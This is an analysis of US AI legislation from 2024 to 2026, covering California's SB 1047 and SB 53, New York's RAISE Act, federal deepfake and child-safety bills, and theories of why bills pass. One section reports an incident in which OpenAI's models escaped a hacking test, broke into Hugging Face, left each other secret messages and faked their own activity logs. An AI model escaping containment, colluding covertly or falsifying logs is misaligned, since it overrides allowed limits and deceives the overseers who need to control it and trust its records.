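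The state Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1 in May 2024. In August, Wiener accepted amendments that replaced a proposed new agency with a smaller board and stopped the Attorney General from suing over careless practices before harm occurred. The Assembly then passed the bill 48 to 16, and the Senate accepted the changes 30 to 9. R Street, a free-market think tank that thought the bill too blunt, still says it went through a proper process of hearings, public testimony and rewrites.

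OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical", Mission Local reports. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and gave two main reasons. He said it ignored how and where people use a system, so it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He also said that covering only the largest models could create "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

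Newsom's first objection implies that the bill covered too much, and his second implies that it covered too little. A bill could meet both objections by regulating risky uses of AI regardless of the model's size. The law he signed a year later instead uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so his second objection also applies to it.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), which announced the veto, also lists 18 AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days, though its text gives the total as 17. Nine deal with deepfakes or digital replicas. One created a crime of distributing sexually explicit fakes that cause serious distress, another required social media platforms to set up a way to report and remove such images, and three covered election material. All 18 passed the same legislature in the same session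 as SB 1047.

### A bill that grew after the Senate had passed it

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he appointed three academics to lead a study of frontier AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment think tank. In a draft published in March 2025, their group asked lawmakers to consider requiring companies to disclose risks, having third parties evaluate models, protecting whistleblowers and assessing whether a system for reporting harmful models is needed, according to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025). The group published the final version on 17 June.

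Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January. The original bill included whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster for researchers, and it met little opposition. LegiScan's record of the bill, *CA SB53* (2025), shows that a Senate committee recommended it for the consent calendar in April. The full Senate passed it 37 to 0 on 28 May.

On 8 July, after the experts had reported, Wiener amended SB 53 to add public safety plans and incident reports. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented these as the experts' recommendations. The Senate's unanimous vote had therefore been for a much smaller bill. It voted on the new duties only once, on 13 September, when it accepted the Assembly's version 29 to 8. No Senate committee had examined them that year, though senators knew the subject because they had voted on stricter duties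 in 2024.

The Assembly's committees did the detailed work on the bill. An analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), prepared for a hearing on 11 September, lists what the sponsors had given up since July "to address opposition concerns". Anthropic supported the bill. Two industry groups opposed it outright, and three more, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless amended. OpenAI also lobbied against it. The final text had been in print for only six days by the hearing, so some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, according to the analysis.

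| Clause | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Duty to take reasonable care; Attorney General could sue over harm | No duty of care | No duty of care |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | Developer must disclose whether it can | No requirement |
| Independent audits | Every year | Every year from 2030 | Developer must describe how it uses outside assessors |
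| Safety plan | Required before training | Public | Public, for companies with over $500 million in revenue |
| Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | To the Attorney General | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Only employees who work on critical safety risks |
| Maximum fine | A share of the training cost | $10 million | $1 million |

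The July version of SB 53 replaced SB 1047's shutdown duty with a disclosure requirement, according to an earlier analysis for the same Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The signed text has neither. The audit clause disappeared between the July and September versions, which CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces. The whistleblower clause was also narrowed late, so much that Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, considers the protection largely an illusion. An engineer who notices a danger outside their own job has no protection under SB 53, though California's general whistleblower law still covers reports of illegal conduct.

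In two smaller changes that drew less attention, the sponsors removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers and limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable risks that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

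Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce these risks, how they protect a model's weights from theft, and how they manage the models they use internally. They must follow that framework and publish a report with each new model. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours instead of the usual 15 days.

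The law sets no safety standard. A company complies by following its own framework, however weak, and promising more raises its risk of a fine, so the law rewards vague promises. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defends this approach in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules and that mandatory transparency holds companies to their commitments. That is a good reason to start with disclosure but a weaker reason to drop audits, because an auditor could check a company against its own framework without the state writing technical rules.

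### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, passed on 12 June 2025 by 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. The sponsors had already dropped independent audits and whistleblower protection. But the bill still contained a substantive safety standard, which barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

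Hochul had until the end of the year to act. Besides signing or vetoing a bill outright, New York governors can agree to a chapter amendment, in which they sign the bill on condition that legislators promptly pass a second one changing it. The first version formally becomes law, but the governor has already negotiated its replacement in private.

Hochul proposed a complete rewrite of the bill. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes a stalemate in which she treated her proposal as a best offer and legislators could not accept a bill that weak. They reversed some of the weakening before she signed it on 19 December. New York Law Journal (2025) attributes her changes to aggressive lobbying by technology companies and others, and judges that the final law went no further in substance than SB 53. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*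 (2025), Gounardes still called the law nation-leading and a win despite millions of dollars in lobbying.

The second bill repeals the entire article that legislators approved in June and replaces it with a new one, according to the text from the New York State Senate. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). It applies from 1 January 2027, so no company will have to follow the text that passed 58 to 1.

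The rewrite of New York's RAISE Act removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The company-size test and most of the duties now match California's, but legislators kept a shorter reporting deadline. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining, or reasonably believing, that it occurred, and within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk (PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*). The act also creates an oversight office that can write rules, and large developers must file disclosure statements with the office and help fund it (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). California's sponsors had given up similar rulemaking power, which may matter more in the long run than the shorter deadline. The rewrite also widened the act by adding loss of control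 to the listed risks and lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths to 50.

Illinois has since enacted a third frontier-AI law, SB 315, which requires independent evaluation. So a state legislature can pass an audit requirement, even though California and New York dropped theirs.

| Measure | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Days from introduction | 249 to the final vote, but 67 from the amendment that added the safety plans | About three months to passage; 288 more days until Hochul signed the final text |
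| Earlier versions | SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024 | None in New York |
| Hearings | Nine committee sittings, four of them after the July amendment | No public hearing reported |
| Changes to the text | Seven rounds of amendments | Two rounds before passage, then a complete replacement |
| Floor debate | Not timed in the bill's history | No timing published |
| Recorded floor votes | 37 to 0, 59 to 7 and 29 to 8 | 58 to 1 and 119 to 22, then new votes on the replacement |
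| Who could have stopped it | The governor; legislative leaders; a majority of either chamber | The same |

SB 53 received far more public scrutiny than the TAKE IT DOWN Act or the DEFIANCE Act, though the process was rushed in the last eight days, when members had the final text. The public debate over the RAISE Act was about a different text from the one negotiated in private.

### Deepfake laws and the Republican-led states

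Three states have frontier-AI laws, but far more have enacted laws against specific harms. By May 2025 more than half had legislated on deepfakes, mostly sexual images and child abuse material, and at least 16 had passed laws in 2024 on AI in elections, according to Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025).

The vote margins differ less than those totals suggest. In 2026 Gounardes and Bores also passed the Stop Deepfakes Act, which would require AI systems, large platforms and state agencies to attach or preserve data showing where synthetic content came from. The Senate approved it 60 to 1 and the Assembly 141 to 0 (O'Donnell Solutions' *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026)). A year earlier, their RAISE Act had passed the Senate 58 to 1 and the Assembly 119 to 22. The 22 Assembly members who opposed it were far too few to stop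 it. One pair of bills cannot establish a typical margin, but California's SB 1047 also passed the legislature with comfortable majorities before the governor vetoed it.

A popular law can still fail in court. A federal judge blocked one of California's election deepfake laws in 2024, weeks after Newsom signed it, because it restricted speech.

Even narrow bills struggled in Republican-led states in 2026. Florida lawmakers spent months on measures that Governor Ron DeSantis had promoted, including one to stop AI systems from using people's names and likenesses without consent. House Speaker Danny Perez preferred to let federal regulators lead. A separate bill requiring parents' consent for some children's chatbot accounts was stuck in committee for almost two months. Utah's legislature ended its session on 6 March without passing any of several AI bills, including Representative Doug Fiefia's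 proposal to make AI companies publish safety and child-protection plans (Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026)).

The White House was pressing states to wait for a national standard. Brad Carson, who runs an AI policy group that favours regulation, said officials at a "choke point", such as a governor or a speaker, get intimidated. Perez may just have believed in a federal standard, but Carson is right that power lies at these choke points. One leader could hold up a bill that many members supported, as the U.S. House leadership did with the DEFIANCE Act.

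Like California, Republican-led Texas narrowed a broad AI bill before enacting it in 2025. Representative Giovanni Capriglione first proposed rules for all high-risk AI systems, then replaced them with a bill that mainly covered the government's own use of AI and banned a few specific practices. He told Bloomberg Government that it works better to target "things that we absolutely do not want" AI to do than what it might do in theory. Virginia's legislature kept its bill on algorithmic discrimination broad, and the Republican governor vetoed it.

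### How the laws have worked so far

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Within six weeks, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public allegation of a violation. It said OpenAI had released a coding model that reached the "high risk" level for cybersecurity in the company's own framework, without the safeguards the framework requires at that level. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI denied breaking the law. The dispute depends on the wording of a document that OpenAI wrote and can revise, which is the weakness of a law that binds companies only to their own promises. Still, without SB 53, OpenAI would have had no legal duty to follow that document.

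In July, OpenAI's models escaped an internal test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A state official told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report.

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Three of the four categories require actual harm, at minimum bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that California's law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold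 and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, and the law's wording supports their reading.

They wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, after the state had given its answer, two AI research groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported that the models' agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Those findings make deception much easier to establish and leave catastrophic risk as the main point in dispute.

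The loss-of-control category requires actual harm, and the sponsors had narrowed such categories in the summer of 2025. Under broader wording, the state might have received a report on the escape alone. It would have contained little, since the law requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. The law also exempts the report from public records requests.

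The public learned more from the METR and Redwood report, but OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. It limited the investigators to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. An auditor with a legal mandate would not have needed to accept those limits.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The bill's text partly supports this claim, because it would have required reports of models acting on their own in ways that demonstrably raised the risk of mass harm, even without injury or deception. OpenAI could still have disputed the level of risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, argues that SB 1047's audits and duties would have helped prevent such escapes. An annual audit might have found weak monitoring but would probably have missed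 the unknown software flaw that the models exploited.

Nobody outside the companies knows how well they are complying. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing. California's first summary of incident reports is due by 1 January 2027.

It is also uncertain which developers the law covers. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that only three public models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations by May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. If they are right, the main duties would not apply to Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill. But outside estimates are rough and leave out unreleased models, and the law covers a developer as soon as it starts a training run intended to pass the threshold. The state can no longer change the definition by regulation,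 and its Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen its law by requiring monitoring of models during training and testing, and tighter security throughout development, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the safeguards might still be necessary. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned Newsom that young companies often cannot absorb such costs. The law's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which weakens the concern about smaller companies unless the legislature lowers that limit.

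Newsom has moved back towards SB 1047, the bill he vetoed. He signed two laws on auditing in 2026. SB 813 sets up state-approved bodies that can assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors from 2029, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that he ordered state agencies on 18 September to work out stronger rules. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes the resulting proposals, which include state safety standards, compulsory independent testing and the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They also go beyond SB 1047 by letting the state cap the use of AI systems to design their successors.

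*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats this sequence as the point of SB 53, whose disclosures were meant to produce the evidence for later rules. Cuéllar, a co-author, helped lead Newsom's expert group and has since joined Anthropic. The report's argument would be stronger if the law had produced the evidence that changed Newsom's position, but that evidence came from a break-in that the victim detected and OpenAI disclosed voluntarily.

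Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the proposals need a new bill and his successor's signature. The new rules would not apply before January 2028 unless two-thirds of each chamber vote for an urgency clause.

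## Why some AI bills meet no objection and others do

Breadth alone does not explain which AI bills pass. California and New York enacted broad safety laws, while the narrow DEFIANCE Act still lacks a House vote. The table compares 14 bills and provisions from 2024 to 2026. "Scrutiny" covers hearings, markups, floor debate and recorded votes.

| Measure | Scope | Who bears the cost | Organised opponents | Effect on state law | New agency powers | Scrutiny | Outcome by early December 2026 |
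|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Real and fake sexual images | People who publish them; platforms | Digital-rights groups | Leaves it in force | FTC enforces removal | A hearing, two markups, one recorded vote | Became law in May 2025 |
| DEFIANCE Act | Sexual deepfakes | People who make, share or request them | None prominent | Leaves equal or stronger laws in force | None | One speech of ten minutes | Passed the Senate twice; no House vote |
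| COPPA 2.0 | Minors' data and advertising to minors | Online services | None that led to an objection in 2026 | No dispute reported | FTC enforces new rules | A recorded Senate vote in 2024 | Passed the Senate, but not the House |
| NO FAKES Act | Any realistic copy of a voice or face | Platforms; people who distribute copies | Free-speech groups | 2025 version overrode some laws | None | A hearing, a markup, earlier versions | One senator blocked it |
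| KOSA | Design of platforms that minors use | Platforms | Industry and free-speech groups | 2024 version let states go further | FTC enforces a duty of care | Many hearings, markups, recorded Senate votes | Passed the Senate in 2024; no floor vote since |
| GUARD Act | AI companions for minors | Chatbot companies; adults who must prove their age | Industry and privacy groups | No dispute reported | Criminal penalties, no new regulator | A hearing, a markup | Committee approved it 22 to 0; no floor vote |
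| State-law moratorium | Most state AI laws | State governments | Governors, attorneys general, children's groups | Suspends it | None | One markup, one recorded vote | Senate removed it 99 to 1 |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Defense Department's study of advanced AI | Defense Department | None | None | Study and reports | Part of a 3,000-page bill | Became law in December 2025 |
| GAIN AI Act | Chip sales to China | Chipmakers | Nvidia, with White House support | None | Wider export controls | No vote on removing it | Negotiators dropped it in 2025 |
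| Warner's safety bill | Severe risks of frontier models | Frontier developers | None on record | Leaves it in force | A new board sets standards | A short floor exchange | One senator blocked it |
| Senate Commerce draft | Catastrophic risks of AI | Frontier developers | None on record; OpenAI supportive | Overrides it | Government could block models | None | No sign of an introduced bill |
| SB 1047 (California) | Severe risks of frontier models | Frontier developers | OpenAI and others | Is a state law | Attorney General could sue over harm | Hearings, amendments, recorded votes | Governor vetoed it in 2024 |
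| SB 53 (California) | Severe risks of frontier models | Large frontier developers | OpenAI and industry groups; Anthropic in favour | Is a state law | State collects incident reports | Nine committee sittings, three recorded votes | Governor signed it in 2025 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Severe risks of frontier models | Large frontier developers | Technology companies | Is a state law | A new office can write rules | Recorded votes, then a private rewrite | Governor signed it in 2025 |

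Even the two sexual-deepfake bills met objections. Sponsors of the bills in the table asked the Senate for unanimous consent at least nine times, and five of the requests succeeded. In 2024 Cory Booker blocked the TAKE IT DOWN Act and Cynthia Lummis blocked the DEFIANCE Act. Chuck Schumer complained that "only one member" had stood in the way of the DEFIANCE Act, Axios (2024) reported. The Senate later passed each bill twice. The fifth successful request was for COPPA 2.0. Ted Cruz blocked the only requests made so far for the NO FAKES Act and Warner's bill. Any explanation therefore also has to cover why some sponsors can get past an objection and others can't.

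### Who pays and who benefits

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a small group or on many people. Stanford's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* sets out the four combinations. When a small group gains and everyone pays a little, as with federal money for rivers and harbours, the group lobbies and hardly anyone else notices. When one small group would gain and another would lose, as in telecommunications, the two groups fight each other. When costs and benefits are both spread across everyone, the outcome depends mostly on what the majority wants. Sponsors have the hardest time when a few people would lose a lot and the many who gain have little reason to get involved, as with closing a tax loophole. Wilson called this "entrepreneurial politics" because somebody has to take up the cause on behalf of the people who would gain.

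Broad safety bills belong in that last group. An article by Melnick on environmental law includes the same reasoning about clean air, where each citizen gains a little and a small number of companies bear the costs. Frontier AI is a more extreme case, because a handful of developers would bear the costs and the public would gain a lower chance of a disaster that might not have happened anyway. Wilson's scheme explains why such bills start at a disadvantage, but Congress has passed some of them, including the 1966 car-safety law and the acid-rain rules it added to the Clean Air Act.

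Applying Wilson's scheme to deepfakes also requires asking whether the people a law burdens can organise. Those who post fake nudes are a small group with a lot to lose, but they have no trade association. Platforms do, so it matters how much the TAKE IT DOWN Act would change what they already did. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) describes Wilson's method as classifying the change in costs and benefits that a policy brings. That change was small for a company that already processed copyright complaints.

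The state-law moratorium fits Wilson's theory less well. AI companies would have gained a lot and the public would have lost a little in every state, so it should have passed with few people noticing, as it did in the House. But state officials also stood to lose their powers, and they were well organised. IAPP attributes Marsha Blackburn's withdrawal from the deal to a letter from 130 organisations, which warned that the exemption for child-safety laws might not work. Politico's *Trump and Big Tech lose in the latest jockeying over AI regulation* describes months of intense lobbying on both sides. Wilson's theory can explain this as a fight between interest groups, but only in hindsight.

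Gustavsson compares Wilson with Theodore Lowi, who classified policies by how likely the government is to coerce people and how that coercion applies. Lowi's scheme explains the steering committee's row in the table better than Wilson's does. The committee deals with AI that could match humans across most tasks, a very broad subject, but nobody fought it because it coerces no company. Neither scheme explains why the DEFIANCE Act is stuck, since its costs would fall on people without lobbyists and the government itself would punish nobody.

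### The member whose vote decides

Keith Krehbiel argues that a bill's fate usually depends on the vote to end a filibuster or override a veto, rather than on winning a simple majority. If the 100 senators were ranked from the bill's strongest supporter to its strongest opponent, the 60th would normally decide whether debate ends. If the President vetoed the bill, the 67th would decide whether the Senate could override him, and the House would need two-thirds as well. When the deciding member prefers the status quo, the law doesn't change, whichever party has the majority. Krehbiel therefore expects gridlock even when one party controls Congress and the presidency, and expects the bills that do pass to have support from both parties.

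A single senator can block a bill under unanimous consent, while cloture needs only 60 votes, so a small rise in controversy does far more damage under unanimous consent. Suppose, for illustration, that each senator independently has a 1% chance of objecting to a bill. The chance that nobody objects is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If each senator's chance of objecting rises to 3%, the chance that nobody objects falls to about 5%. A bill that 97 senators would accept would easily get the votes for cloture but would almost certainly fail by unanimous consent. Real senators influence one another and their staff negotiate, so the true figures would differ, but the effect would be in the same direction.

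California's votes on SB 1047 and SB 53 are a good test of the veto part of the theory. Overriding a veto there takes 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. SB 1047 got 30 in the Senate and 48 in the Assembly, six short of the Assembly threshold, and it failed when Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 got 29 and 59, enough in both chambers, but Newsom signed it, so no override vote tested whether that support would hold.

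New York is evidence against the theory. The RAISE Act passed with the votes of 58 of 63 senators and 119 of 150 Assembly members, well over the two-thirds needed to override a veto, yet Governor Kathy Hochul still obtained a complete rewrite. Legislators evidently preferred a weaker law to a public fight with a governor of their own party.

Krehbiel's theory better explains the federal safety bills. President Trump has called the danger a hoax, so a sponsor has to plan for a veto, and none of these bills has shown close to the 67 Senate votes needed to override one. But the theory has trouble explaining what happened to KOSA in 2024 and to the DEFIANCE Act. The Senate passed KOSA 91 to 3 and passed the DEFIANCE Act in January without objection. If only members' policy positions mattered in the House, some version of each should have come up for a vote there in the same Congress. The theory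 leaves out the Speaker's power to prevent a vote.

### Leaders who keep bills off the floor

In *Non-Party Government*, Curry and Lee summarise Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins's view that members of the majority party give their leaders, or "senior partners", power over the agenda for two purposes. Leaders use it to block bills that would divide the party and to pass laws that members can advertise at the next election.

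The deepfake bills fit the second purpose well. Republicans could take credit for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, while credit for the DEFIANCE Act would go to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Axios (2025) reported that Omny Miranda Martone, whose organisation helped write the DEFIANCE Act, expected it to pass the Senate "very quickly" and the House a few months later, as the TAKE IT DOWN Act had. The Senate took almost eight months, and the House still hasn't voted. Nothing in the text of the bills explains the difference. In one respect the DEFIANCE Act should have been easier to pass, because the Center for Democracy and Technology, a free-speech group, backed it and had not backed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group, also supports it in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*

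The first purpose, avoiding a split in the party, fits these cases less well. Few Republicans seem to oppose the DEFIANCE Act, so blocking it doesn't protect them from a split. And in May 2025 House leaders held a vote on a moratorium that divided their party, the reverse of what Cox and McCubbins would expect. The leaders may not have foreseen the split, but by December they knew about it and left preemption out of the defence bill.

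The theory also works better in the House than in the Senate. John Thune can decline to schedule the GUARD Act, but he could not stop Warner from making a request or make Cruz withdraw an objection.

### Scarce floor time

*Congress and the Politics of Problem Solving* (2012), by E. Scott Adler and John Wilkerson, starts from the idea that members of both parties want voters to see them solving problems. Congress has limited time, and spending deadlines and expiring laws take up much of it. Leaders fill the rest with bills that have broad support and need little attention. Wilkerson also helped count the bills that became law inside other bills, which fits this account because a rider needs no floor time of its own.

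If opponents had used every delay, three bills could have filled the 33 shared working days that Duball counted in the 2026 calendar on 21 July. No leader would spend a third of that time on the GUARD Act while senators who had just voted for it in committee were still asking for changes.

The scarcity of floor time explains why one objection is so damaging and why sponsors try to attach their bills to the defence bill. It doesn't help predict who will object, and it doesn't explain what happened to the Commerce draft, whose negotiators included the majority leader but had not agreed on a text. Cruz told Everett and Gold that he was "frustrated" by the lack of agreement. The Senate debated KOSA for days in 2024, but the bill then died in the House, which could have passed it in less than an hour under suspension of the rules.

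Opponents in the California and New York legislatures can't use up weeks of debate, so a broad bill takes little of leaders' time. California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act passed their legislatures while opponents were still fighting them. In the U.S. Senate, a broad AI bill facing such opposition would need cloture.

### Both parties or nothing

Curry and Lee (2020), in *Unified or divided government*, report that roughly 90% of laws pass the House with majorities of both parties in favour, about the same share as in the 1970s. They also followed 265 goals that majority parties set themselves between 1985 and 2018. The parties failed completely on 49% of these goals under divided government and on 43% under unified government. One Republican staffer told Curry and Lee that "Members tend to go in groups," and they argue that the parties have become so cohesive that a leader can seldom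 win over only a few opponents and has to win over most of the other party or none of it.

They found that only 19 of the majority's successes in more than three decades came from passing a bill over the minority's strong opposition. More often the majority dropped the controversial parts, sought broad support from the start, or traded one party's priority for the other's. In an article on the same research, they explain that they studied only recorded votes, which leaves out laws that Congress passed by voice vote or unanimous consent. Including those laws would probably make Congress look even more bipartisan.

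The moratorium and Warner's bill were the only two federal proposals in the table whose known backers all came from one party, and both failed. Nearly all the other bills have support from both parties, so that support doesn't distinguish the bills that succeed from those that fail. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* notes that each federal bill it discusses has a cosponsor from the other party, including Josh Hawley's plan for government testing of frontier models, which is still in committee.

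The TAKE IT DOWN Act's sponsors sought broad support from the start. California's sponsors dropped the controversial parts of SB 1047, but to satisfy companies and a Democratic governor rather than the other party. In June 2026 the White House tried a trade, offering to support KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and national age checks in return for preempting some state AI laws. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that free-speech groups objected. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reports that lawmakers, advocates and officials with very different priorities resisted the offer, while the leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee from both parties were trying to put their own child-safety bills into the defence bill. Most Democrats find preemption unacceptable, and Curry and Lee say a trade works only if neither side has to accept such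 a term.

### Openings after events

John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a proposal moves when people recognise a problem, someone has a solution ready, and the political mood is favourable. These conditions usually develop separately, and he called the moment when they coincide a policy window. Policy windows close quickly. A scandal or disaster can open one, but officials then turn to a proposal that already exists.

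The DEFIANCE Act is a clear example. The Senate had already passed a version when the Grok scandal broke. The chip controls may become another, because their sponsors had spent a year on them when the story about Jensen Huang came out in November.

In September 2026, Congress had an opening to pass an AI safety law but no bill ready. OpenAI's models had escaped a test in July, and by mid-September Solender saw a rare bipartisan moment. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate but expected no quick path to legislation. No committee had marked up any of the main Senate safety bills, and the President was opposed.

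This explanation is the hardest to refute, because anyone can look back at a failed bill and decide that one of the three things was missing. A testable version is that senators pass by unanimous consent only AI bills they have seen before. All five successful requests fit. A committee had approved the TAKE IT DOWN Act before the Senate first passed it, and the other four bills had already come before the full Senate in some form. Warner's bill also fits, because it was new to senators and did not pass. Familiarity is not enough by itself, though, since the NO FAKES Act has not passed after three years of drafts.

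### What narrowness stands in for

After the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act in January 2026, an article in Reason gave only three AI bills a strong chance of becoming law: the DEFIANCE Act, the NO FAKES Act and the GUARD Act. None had become law by early December. All three address identifiable harms and have support in both parties, so those qualities are poor predictors of enactment, at least within a single Congress.

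A bill can be "narrow" in its subject or in what it demands. The steering committee measure covers an enormous subject but requires only a report. The GAIN AI Act dealt with one product and a few buyers, and Nvidia fought it because it would have changed whom the company could sell to first. The GUARD Act concerns AI companions for children but would make every adult user prove their age. COPPA 2.0 covers a whole industry with rules that a company can check. Andrew Zack of the Family Online Safety Institute told the Miami Herald that COPPA 2.0 was more likely to pass because its protections are narrow, evidently referring to what the bill demands. In the table, a bill's outcome in the Senate tracks its demands, and its subject hardly matters.

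Industry consent is neither necessary nor sufficient for an AI bill to pass. Most of the big platforms backed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law. But major technology firms also backed the NO FAKES Act, OpenAI endorsed the DEFIANCE Act and supported the Commerce draft, and all three are stuck. California enacted SB 53 over the opposition of OpenAI and several industry groups. Industry consent probably matters most when a bill needs unanimous consent in the Senate, because a company then has to persuade only one senator to object. It is hard to name a bill that passed this way while a large industry was campaigning against it.

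Senators find it harder to object to a bill when its supporters can point to an identifiable victim. Elliston Berry and Paris Hilton made objecting unpleasant, as did the parents who testified about chatbots. Some senators will still object if they can cite free speech or privacy. Cruz and Alex Padilla voiced doubts about the GUARD Act despite the parents' testimony, and Ron Wyden and Rand Paul held up KOSA in 2024. Warner had no such victim to cite, so Cruz risked little by objecting to his bill.

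**A powerful sponsor** counts for little in the Senate. Lummis blocked Durbin's bill in 2024, when Durbin chaired the Judiciary Committee, but nobody blocked it in 2026, when he was in the minority. Cruz stopped Warner's AI bill in the same period that Warner got two modest bills through. Durbin also introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would make developers liable when their systems cause harm. Reason reports that Hawley was its only cosponsor. One of Durbin's AI bills therefore passed unopposed while another drew almost no support, which suggests that the difference lies in what the bills demand. In the House, where leaders control the floor, the sponsor's party seems to matter a great deal.

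**No new regulator.** Only one federal bill in the table, Warner's, would have created a new regulator for private companies. It has not passed, but one bill is too few to show a pattern. Opponents object more to agency discretion than to new agencies. The RAISE Act set up a new office and became law, while KOSA would rely on the existing FTC and still draws the complaint that an agency would decide what "reasonable" means.

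Disputes over overriding state law have been the most consistent obstacle to AI bills. Every federal proposal to override state AI laws across the board has failed or stalled. A broad bill that overrides state laws loses the support of most Democrats and some Republicans, while one that doesn't loses the support of Senator Ted Cruz. Deepfake bills avoid this problem because companies gain little from overriding state deepfake laws, which mostly punish individuals.

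Broad bills probably meet more objections because they contain more separate things to object to. Cruz had three objections to Warner's bill, over agency power, state law and haste, and one would have been enough to block it. The way a bill is drafted can also add objections. Tori Hirsch, a lawyer at the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, told the Miami Herald that listing exemptions in Cruz's own chatbot bill helps, but that anything left off the list then starts to look covered. If this explanation is right, narrowness matters a lot for unanimous consent and for riders that need a chairman's approval, much less under majority rule, and hardly at all once a bill reaches the House desk.

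### Few cases and hidden objections

Fourteen measures are too few to distinguish between six explanations, and the measures aren't independent of one another. Cruz sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act, wrote the Senate's version of the moratorium, led the talks on the Commerce draft, chairs the committee that holds Hawley's bill, and made both of the floor objections in September 2026. Some of the apparent patterns across AI bills may therefore reflect one senator's influence. His feud with Blackburn also complicates the comparison. After she abandoned their deal in 2025, IAPP judged that KOSA and the NO FAKES Act had become less likely to pass, for reasons unrelated to their text. He will no longer chair the committee in the new Congress, which will show how much depended on him.

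Selection also partly explains why bills that move quickly are uncontroversial, since leaders and sponsors mostly pick bills they expect to pass. Live requests such as Warner's have the opposite bias, toward bills likely to meet an objection. A fair comparison would cover all the AI bills that sponsors tried to clear, but nobody outside the cloakrooms has that list.

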